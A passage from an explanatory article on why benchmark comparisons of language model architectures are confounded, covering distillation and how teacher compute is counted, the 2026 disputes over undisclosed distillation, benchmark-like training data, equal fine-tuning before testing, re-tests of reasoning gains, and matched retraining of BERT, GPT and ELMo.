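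These methods don't suit every architecture equally. A network without attention layers has no attention scores to match, so its developers would have to leave out that part of the loss or invent a substitute. If the network then scored lower than a distilled BERT-like model, the difference could come from the architecture or from the weaker form of distillation.

### Training on text that the teacher has written

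Matching probabilities or hidden states requires direct access to the teacher. Developers who use another company's model through an API, an interface for sending it requests over the internet, mostly receive text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original technique is impossible with such models because their APIs do not provide the information it needs. He describes today's distillation as a use of synthetic data, in which developers collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to predict them.

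The student then trains with the ordinary word-prediction loss, as it would on answers written by a person. This gives the student less information per word than the teacher's full probabilities would. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, the text contains only the word it picked. But a written answer can include a long chain of reasoning, and developers can discard bad answers before training. In a later note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts the usual size of such datasets at around a million prompts and says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part.

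With any of these methods, the student's score partly reflects the teacher. In the formula accuracy = *f*(*A*, *T*, *N*), the teacher is part of the training recipe *T*, but it also has its own architecture and training recipe. A laboratory with an excellent large model can therefore produce a strong small model of ordinary design.

Busbridge and colleagues, a team mainly at Apple, measured this dependence by training teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, so a large teacher and a smaller one trained for longer should be interchangeable if they predict text equally well. Beyond a certain point, though, a better teacher becomes too hard to imitate and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. A given teacher may suit one student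 better than another, so giving two architectures the same teacher doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either.

### Distillation against training from scratch

Small distilled models had a good reputation before anyone ran the obvious control, training the same small network from scratch with the same resources. Bui and colleagues looked at four influential papers and found that none had done this. The DistilBERT paper compared the student only with its teacher. The TinyBERT paper did compare its student with a model of the same architecture, but the two had received very different amounts of training.

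Bui and colleagues expected training from scratch to do as well as distillation. Running the teacher takes time, so a student without one can process more text, and earlier work on scaling suggested that small models can make up much of their disadvantage by training on more text. The researchers used the smaller BERT model, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, to teach a 6-layer student with 67 million. In a second experiment, they used the 24-layer BERT model, with 340 million parameters, to teach a 12-layer student. All students started from random parameters and trained on books and Wikipedia. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on each task with the same eight combinations of batch size and learning rate.

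Bui and colleagues first trained each student from scratch for one pass through the text, then gave each distillation method the same amount of time. In that time, the models trained from scratch processed 4.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the distilled ones 2.6 billion, a ratio of about 1.8. In a further experiment with the 6-layer student, they used the same text but allowed about six times as much training, so every method had to reuse some of the text. The model trained from scratch processed 27.9 billion tokens and the distilled ones between 15.4 and 15.6 billion.

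| Average on seven GLUE development sets | 6 layers, no repeated text | 12 layers, no repeated text | 6 layers, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 77.3 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| Plain distillation | 76.9 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| MiniLM | 78.5 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| TinyBERT | 78.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |

Without repeated text, training from scratch roughly tied with plain distillation, scoring 0.4 points higher with 6 layers and 0.1 higher with 12. It lost to TinyBERT by 1.5 and 0.6 points, and to MiniLM by 1.2 and 2.4. (Bui and colleagues give the last figure as 1.4, but the task scores they report average 80.5 and 78.1.) When the text had to be repeated, every distillation method beat training from scratch, by 1.3 to 2.4 points. Bui and colleagues suggest that distillation extracts more from limited text, while training from scratch needs fresh text to benefit from its speed.

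CoLA, the grammar task, has a large effect on the averages. With 6 layers and no repeated text, training from scratch scored 47.3 on CoLA, plain distillation 44.8 and TinyBERT 40.8. On the other six tasks, training from scratch and plain distillation both averaged 82.3, and TinyBERT averaged 2.8 points more. With repeated text, plain distillation scored 58.3 on CoLA and training from scratch 50.5. Excluding CoLA reduces plain distillation's average lead there from 1.3 points to 0.2. TinyBERT and MiniLM still clearly outperform training from scratch without CoLA, so the evidence for them is much stronger than for plain distillation.

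This experiment held the architecture and training time equal, but the time counted for the distillation methods included only running the teacher, not pretraining it. The teachers were BERT models pretrained by Google, and some of the students' gains may have come from that pretraining. Bui and colleagues did not closely examine the teacher's budget and recommended studying it. They also warned that the result may not extend to other kinds of model, since Jha and colleagues (2023) had found that MiniLM-style distillation did worse than training from scratch for large models that generate text from left to right.

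### Charging for the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues provide a formula that makes the choice of what to charge explicit:

FLOPs ≈ 3*F*(*N*_S)*D*_S + *F*(*N*_T) × (δ_run × *D*_S + δ_train × 3*D*_T)

*F*(*N*) is the compute that a model with *N* parameters uses for one token's forward pass. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. The first term is the compute for training a student of size *N*_S on *D*_S tokens. The second is the compute for running a teacher of size *N*_T on the same tokens to get its probabilities, plus the compute for pretraining it on *D*_T tokens. Each δ is 1 if the budget includes that part of the teacher's compute, 0 if it doesn't, or a fraction if that part is shared between the student and other uses of the teacher.

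The formula roughly predicts the slowdown that Bui and colleagues measured. If *F*(*N*) is proportional to *N*, training with a teacher takes (3 × 67 + 110) / (3 × 67) = 1.5 times as much compute per token for the 6-layer student, and 2.0 times as much for the 12-layer one. The measured ratio was about 1.8 for both.

Consider an invented case in which a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and was itself the product of training on 140 billion tokens. A common approximation is *F*(*N*) = 2*N*. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact expression, because this one leaves out some of the cost of attention, but it is good enough for an illustration. The costs are:

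- training the student: 3 × 2 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 0.60 × 10²¹ FLOPs
- running the teacher: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 1.40 × 10²¹ FLOPs
- pretraining the teacher: 3 × 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 5.88 × 10²¹ FLOPs

Busbridge and colleagues consider four scenarios, which give very different totals:

| Scenario | Costs included | Total (10²¹ FLOPs) | Tokens the student could train on from scratch for the same compute |
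|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher is free | Student only | 0.60 | 100 billion |
| Teacher already exists | Student, running the teacher | 2.00 | 333 billion |
| Teacher needs training, but developers store its outputs and reuse them | Student, pretraining the teacher | 6.48 | 1,080 billion |
| Teacher needs training and serves one student | All three | 7.88 | 1,313 billion |

Depending on the accounting, the same distilled model should thus be compared with a model trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens or with one trained on 13 times as many. If we divide the teacher's pretraining compute among ten such students but count each student's own use of the teacher in full, the total per student is 2.59 × 10²¹ FLOPs, enough to train each one from scratch on about 430 billion tokens.

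To find out when distillation is worthwhile, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training text and its teacher's loss. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. They concluded that distillation is more efficient than training from scratch only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has uses beyond training one student. With enough text or compute, training from scratch always matches distillation.

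If all of the teacher's pretraining compute counts towards a single student, training that student from scratch always gives a lower loss than distillation. In the invented case, the developers would do better to train the student directly on 1.3 trillion tokens, provided they had that much fresh text. The 7-billion-parameter teacher would also be a poor choice. When all compute is counted and the budget is large, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, because a bigger one takes too much compute to run.

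This is compatible with the results for TinyBERT and MiniLM. Busbridge and colleagues studied students that match only the teacher's output probabilities and measured loss, whereas Bui and colleagues measured GLUE scores after fine-tuning. For plain distillation, the method closest to the one Busbridge and colleagues studied, Bui and colleagues found roughly a tie when they counted the compute used to run the teacher. Methods that also match internal states could have a better trade-off, but neither study tested them with the teacher's training included.

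### What developers of small models disclose

Developers routinely use distillation to make small models, and many acknowledge doing so. Busbridge and colleagues cite reports that distillation outperformed ordinary pretraining for Google's Gemma and Gemini models, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models, but they also cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who got less capable models with it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described distillation as a "widely used and legitimate training method" that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Caixin Global (2026), Meta released its Muse Glimmer model with open weights in August and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

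Readers of such an announcement know not to credit a small model's score to its architecture alone. To compare efficiency, they also need to know which teacher the developers used, what the student imitated, how many tokens the teacher processed or wrote, and whether the published compute includes that work. More of this information is public for Olmo 3. Lambert reports that its supervised fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens and that his team spent millions of GPU hours on synthetic data, using a public supercomputer and donated cloud credits. The team could not have afforded that many GPUs itself. A budget that counted only the final training runs would omit those GPU hours.

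Which costs to count also depends on the question. A company that already runs a large model for customers can reasonably leave out that model's pretraining when it estimates the cost of one more small model. A university without a teacher model would have to train or rent one, so it couldn't achieve the same result at the same price. If the company's small model beats the university's, and both cost the same under the company's accounting, the company has shown that its existing teacher is valuable, but not that its training method is more efficient.

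### The 2026 dispute over undisclosed distillation

The problem is harder when developers do not acknowledge the teacher. In the same February post, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that people had mistaken the laboratories' rapid progress for innovation, when it depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If this is right, the teacher's contribution confounds comparisons of Chinese and American training methods.

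The laboratories had not replied to Fox News's questions about the allegation. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Anthropic had made a similar accusation against Alibaba. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including all four accused companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, that China's Ministry of Commerce had called the US claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones.

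A White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, among other American models, for Kimi K3, which it released in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between the public releases of Fable 5 and K3. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. The timing is a good argument against the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address Anthropic's earlier allegation, which concerned exchanges with Claude models available before the end of February.

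Even if all the alleged exchanges took place, we can't tell from their number how much they improved the student. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. These are evidence of who used Claude and for what, but Anthropic could not observe what the laboratories did with the answers. According to Fox News, the company could not precisely quantify the improvement, although its representative called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial".

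In his February post, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully after pretraining. The same assumption gives DeepSeek only about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. These figures cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic identified, so they may understate the total from all American models.

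But Lambert also thinks that the quantity of text is a crude measure of its effect. Researchers have often found that adding a particular teacher's answers makes the student worse, and the best teacher is often smaller than the strongest model available. In a later note, he adds that after fine-tuning on a teacher's text, developers generate and filter more data and use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn mainly from its own attempts. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance, except in areas where a laboratory is just starting out, such as research-level physics, where a first set of good answers can help a lot.

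Lambert has a stake in this question because he builds open models that rely on other models' text. Anthropic has one too, because it competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips. The direct test of whether the teacher's text helps would be to train the same model with and without it and compare the scores. Neither Anthropic's post nor Lambert's includes such a comparison. Some models trained on Claude's text reportedly identify themselves as Claude, which suggests exposure to that text but doesn't measure any benefit from it.

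Undisclosed distillation also affects claims about cost. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, published by The Next Web, reports the US agencies' objection that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million excludes data obtained through distillation. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. If the agencies are right, the figure covers some of the student's training but omits at least part of the teacher's contribution. Adding what DeepSeek paid for access would give a fuller account of its spending, but still wouldn't cover the teacher's pretraining. To estimate that cost, an outsider would need to know the teacher's size and training data, which American companies generally don't publish for their best models.

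Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its architecture. In an interview covered by *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. The company says that changes including a new attention mechanism made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. According to the same article, Dean Ball, an OpenAI official, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. In September, however, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Ball's concession and OpenAI's accusation could both be true, because distillation can improve a model without explaining most of its ability.

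The 2.5-fold figure could be sound even if Moonshot did use Claude's text. If its engineers trained the old and new designs on the same data and compared them at equal compute, both designs would have had access to any teacher-written text. The comparison could still favour the design that learns better from such text, but the text alone would not produce the gap. K3's lead over another company's model on a public leaderboard, however, could come from differences in training data that neither company has published.

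## Benchmark-like training data and reinforcement learning

A teacher's answers are one of several kinds of training data that can raise a benchmark score. Developers also add exam-style questions to the pretraining text, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores in trial runs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call these practices "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

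Contamination is a separate problem, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data and a model can score well by remembering them. Suppose a benchmark asks which of four cities, labelled A to D, is the capital of Australia. A contaminated training set contains that question and probably its answer. A training set aimed at the test task might instead contain thousands of other four-option questions, on chemistry or law, from which the model learns to compare the options and reply with a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this second practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But it confounds comparisons between models, because developers do it to very different degrees and often don't publish their pretraining data.

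Some technical reports mention benchmark-like training data. Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data, StableLM 2's developers reworded some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering, and the teams behind Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by testing candidates on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to select such data. The researchers scored 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trained a classifier to predict those scores for the rest of the collection, and used the predictions to filter it. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions (about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), so the method mostly finds related text rather than copies of the test.

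### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo's team tested 56 base models, meaning pretrained models with no reported fine-tuning, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks that were prominent at the time: MMLU, which consists of four-option questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps. They estimated each model's pretraining compute *C* as six times its parameters times its training tokens. Then they fitted

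accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × new + *r* + ε

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *c* is the point on the compute scale where models start to beat it, α is how fast accuracy rises after that, and ε is noise. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average gap between new and old models with the same compute. The team chose that date because technical reports began to mention benchmark-like pretraining data around then. Moving it by two months in either direction made little difference.

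Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, with some rising more than 10 points from chance level.

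This alone doesn't prove that test-task training caused the original gap, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. To try to reproduce the gap, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the same task data for one pass and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. After the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

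Differences in training data had also made some model families look better than others. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored near chance. After equal fine-tuning, the three families followed almost the same curve. It would therefore be a mistake to credit Qwen 1.5's lead on these benchmarks to its architecture, because a modest amount of extra training removes that lead.

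The newer models may still represent progress. Many of them are small models trained on far more text than the most compute-efficient amount. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, roughly matches Llama 2 with 70 billion for similar pretraining compute, and it takes much less compute to run. Training a small model for that long normally wastes some compute, so an equal score at equal compute could also mean that better data or design made up for the loss.

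### The same questions in another format

ARC's science questions and those in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also have four options each, but the standard scoring never shows the model the list. It takes whichever option the model considers the most probable continuation of the question, a method called cloze evaluation. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's format, with the options listed and a letter as the answer, and ran MMLU the other way round:

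| Gap between newer and older models, in points | Options not listed | Options listed | Options listed, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The questions are the same in each row, so the newer models' advantage lay mainly in handling the format. This is also good evidence against contamination as the main cause, since a model that had memorised the answers should have benefited in both formats. All three rows used the multiple-choice set collected for MMLU as fine-tuning data, so practice with the format was enough even when the questions came from elsewhere.

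Format practice also affects claims about emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs of pretraining compute and then improved quickly. After fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples, they began to beat chance at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 23 times less. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. GSM8K showed the same pattern. Other researchers had attributed emergence to measuring accuracy, which gives no credit for near misses, but on MMLU the jump remained under a measure that does. If one small architecture scores at chance and another doesn't, the second may simply have had more practice at choosing answer letters.

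### What equal fine-tuning corrects

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuning 61 models separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks. They tried three learning rates each time and kept the best result on held-out data. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%.

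Fine-tuning doesn't seem to create this agreement by pushing every model towards the same behaviour, because the rankings were largely predictable beforehand. Zhang and colleagues found that, for base models, how well a model predicted recent text before any fine-tuning agreed with its benchmark rank afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The differences that remain after fine-tuning therefore seem to come from pretraining.

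*Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for the method. It models benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that, under mild conditions, fine-tuning every model before the test leads to a single stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality. Developers would then gain nothing by training specifically for the benchmark.

Giving every model the same extra practice equalizes their total practice only if they all reach the point where more would not help, and nobody can check this directly. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which suggests that they reached that point there. On two harder benchmarks the gap only narrowed, from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo's team cut MMLU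 Pro down to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and not significant, so poorly matched practice data plausibly explains part of the MMLU Pro gap.

Models also respond differently to the same fine-tuning. At the standard learning rate, accuracy fell for Qwen 2 and four other models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, so the team had to use a rate ten times lower for these five. As a check, the team gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' settings unchanged. The MMLU gap moved by only one point, from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Their high agreement figures therefore apply to benchmarks on which fine-tuning works.

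The choice of practice data can affect scores more than the differences under study. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Some advantages would probably remain whatever public practice set was used. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) warned in an earlier version of their paper that an evaluator could hardly correct for proprietary task data. Memorised test answers would also remain an advantage, since practice on similar questions does not give the other models those answers.

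The computing time required limits who can use the method. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, compared with 400 hours for evaluating them. Many newer benchmarks also have no training set, and some commercial developers don't readily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that one benchmark can substitute for several once their rankings agree, and that developers should make fine-tuning easier.

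### Distortion or ability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on benchmark-like data to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't forbid it, and other athletes took it up. The comparison supports letting every model train on such data, but it doesn't show whether that training makes a model more capable or only raises its benchmark scores.

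The evidence suggests that MMLU scores are distorted. People use MMLU to measure knowledge, but the newer models' lead nearly disappeared when models no longer had to pick a letter. GSM8K is harder to judge. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model the expected form of an answer but also some mathematics, and the researchers did not test GSM8K in a second format that could separate these effects. Equal fine-tuning removed the gap there too, which shows that older models could acquire the skill with little additional training. A model that already has the skill is still more useful to someone who needs it now.

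The right score therefore depends on the claim. The LM-Harmony leaderboard ranks models after equal fine-tuning, and its organisers describe the choice as one between a weaker student who crammed and a stronger one who came unprepared. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents would want the stronger student, so it should look at the adjusted score, as should anyone making a claim about architecture. A company that will use the model unchanged should look at the unadjusted score, provided that the benchmark resembles its work.

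### Which reasoning gains survived re-testing

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train them mainly by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, or by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the second method, a program checks the final answers of several attempts, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In early 2025, many groups published recipes of both kinds and reported large gains in mathematics.

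Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that these groups had tested their models very differently. Some took one answer per question and others averaged over 64, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, ranged from 0 to 0.7. The main benchmark was AIME 2024, an American school competition with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the random seed changed the same model's score by up to 15 points, as did changing the temperature. Running one model on five computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, and another model scored 22.2 with one evaluation program and 17.7 with a different one.

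The team then re-tested the published models with one program on one type of rented machine. They averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks and three on the others, and used the best sampling settings and the appropriate prompt format for each model. Some of their results, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
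| with reinforcement learning (Open-RS1) | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| with reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base model | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| with reinforcement learning (LIMR) | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| with reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |
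| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| with supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

R1-Distill is a small model that had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Several groups tried to improve it further with reinforcement learning, but most of their reported gains did not hold up when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the models. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the re-test found no significant gain. DeepScaleR was the exception, and its lead of about 8 points on AIME 2024 held up on the 2025 competition.

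Reinforcement learning helped base models. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on Qwen2.5-Math by 12 and 15 points on MATH500. Their gains on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test. That is plausible, but all of these models solved only about three of the thirty 2025 questions, which leaves little room to see a difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that ordinary instruction tuning remained better than reinforcement learning, except for Open Reasoner Zero. Their results are more mixed. Oat-Zero scores below Qwen's instruction-tuned version on MATH500 but well above it on AIME 2024, and Open Reasoner Zero beats its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of the six benchmarks, all but Minerva.

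Supervised fine-tuning gave the steadiest improvements, including on AIME 2025, but this doesn't show that it is the better method. OpenThinker trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so its score partly reflects a much stronger teacher, while the reinforcement-learning models learned from their own attempts. The supervised and reinforcement-learning models also started from different models. A fair test of the methods would need to use the same starting model and account for the teacher's contribution.

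Wang and Heckel doubt that the gains over base models reflect better reasoning at all. They briefly trained each model with reinforcement learning, first on a single labelled question and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math 7B led the base model by 27 points on average in the published results, but the gap almost disappeared after this training. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5 on MATH500, while a version with earlier reinforcement learning scored 46.3. Distilled R1 models kept their lead, which suggests they had learned something from their teacher that brief training couldn't supply.

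A jump from 0.6 to 40.5 must come partly from learning the format, because a model could hardly learn the mathematics from scratch from one labelled question. But the course is itself reinforcement learning, so the base models that caught up had received the same kind of training as the models they were compared with. The result shows that the published recipes added little beyond a course that needs only one labelled question, but it can't show how much of the shared gain came from familiarity and how much from better reasoning. The course also uses the test questions, as did the transductive fine-tuning behind Vega v1's GLUE entry, although Wang and Heckel found nearly equal accuracy on questions they had held back.

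### Gains that depend on the starting model

The same reinforcement learning can appear to help some models much more than others. Hochlehnert's team re-tested three models from one project, SimpleRL-Zoo. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning added 10.7 points to the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 2.0 to the mathematics version of the same size, and 0.3 to a general model with 1.5 billion parameters. The mathematics version had a much shorter limit on its answers, so part of the difference may come from the test.

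Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this dependence with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models of one architecture, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games. Next they fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. In the reinforcement-learning stage the models solved chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct. Over the range they tested, the success rate *R* followed

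*R*(*C*) = *R*_ref + *B* × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*_ref)

where *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*_ref is a reference amount of it and *R*_ref is the success rate at that amount. Each tenfold increase in compute adds *B*. The slope *B* grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and the pretraining loss was a good predictor of the final success rate. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same tendency on mathematics: copies with longer pretraining scored higher and improved faster. Olmo 3 had likewise gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining in *How2Everything*.

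This matters when comparing methods. Suppose two teams use identical reinforcement learning, but one starts from a model with a slope of 4 points and the other from a model with a slope of 8. With ten times the reference compute, the second team will report twice the gain, and readers may attribute the difference to its algorithm.

More preparation doesn't always lead to a larger gain, however. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only on tasks slightly harder than those in its pretraining data. The gains disappeared when pretraining had already covered the task or when the task was too far beyond it. This may explain why R1-Distill, which had trained on many worked solutions, gained less than the base models in the re-test, and why the smallest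 Qwen model barely improved on AIME. A model that never finds a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made correct moves more likely when they had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model reads a smaller, selected set of text, such as mathematics and code. In experiments on six model families reported in *PRISM* (2026), mid-training raised the average over six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning then added 8 to 12. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning was much less effective, and most models stayed near zero on AIME. Models whose mid-training included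 science text scored 17 to 28 points higher on a set of difficult science questions after reinforcement learning than models whose mid-training left it out. A paper that reported only the reinforcement learning stage would credit it with a gain that depended on text the model had read earlier.

It is less clear whether such an advantage lasts through a long run of reinforcement learning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model started about two points ahead of the comparison model on a test of fixing software bugs and kept that lead throughout. The run lasted only 20 steps and used one random seed, and the researchers say the result doesn't show that mid-training increases the gain from reinforcement learning.

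## Retraining rival models under matched conditions

The most direct way to separate the effects of architecture and recipe is to retrain the old and new designs while keeping chosen factors equal. If both designs get the same text, the same number of training steps and similar tuning, those factors can't explain any remaining gap in performance. But no study matches everything, because pretraining is expensive and some factors can't be shared, such as a training objective that works with only one kind of attention. The conclusions we can draw from a study therefore depend on which factors it left unmatched.

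### BERT, GPT and ELMo

BERT's published GLUE scores average 79.1, compared with 74.4 for GPT and 70.3 for ELMo. (These averages count only one of MNLI's two test sets, so those for BERT and GPT are slightly lower than the 79.6 and 75.1 that Devlin and colleagues reported.) Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP*, asked how much of BERT's lead came from its main novelty, predicting masked words from the context on both sides.

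The study trained all three models on BERT's corpus for 1 million steps, using BERT's way of dividing text into word pieces. Each model was a Transformer with 110 million parameters, the attention-based kind of network that BERT and GPT had used from the start. The researchers chose the pretraining learning rate separately for each model and used about the same compute for each search. For each GLUE task, they fine-tuned the whole network with 42 combinations of learning rate, batch size and random seed, and submitted the version that did best on the development set.

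ELMo changed the most. The 2018 original used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and other models took its output as fixed input instead of fine-tuning ELMo itself. In the new version, one Transformer reads from left to right and another from right to left. Each gives a probability for every possible answer, and the model averages the two probabilities for each answer.

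| GLUE average, eight tasks | Published | Retrained, 1 million steps | Retrained, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT (left to right) | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| ELMo (two Transformers when retrained) | 70.3 | 76.8 | – |
| Ensemble of a left-to-right and a right-to-left GPT | – | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Ensemble of two left-to-right GPTs | – | 75.6 | – |

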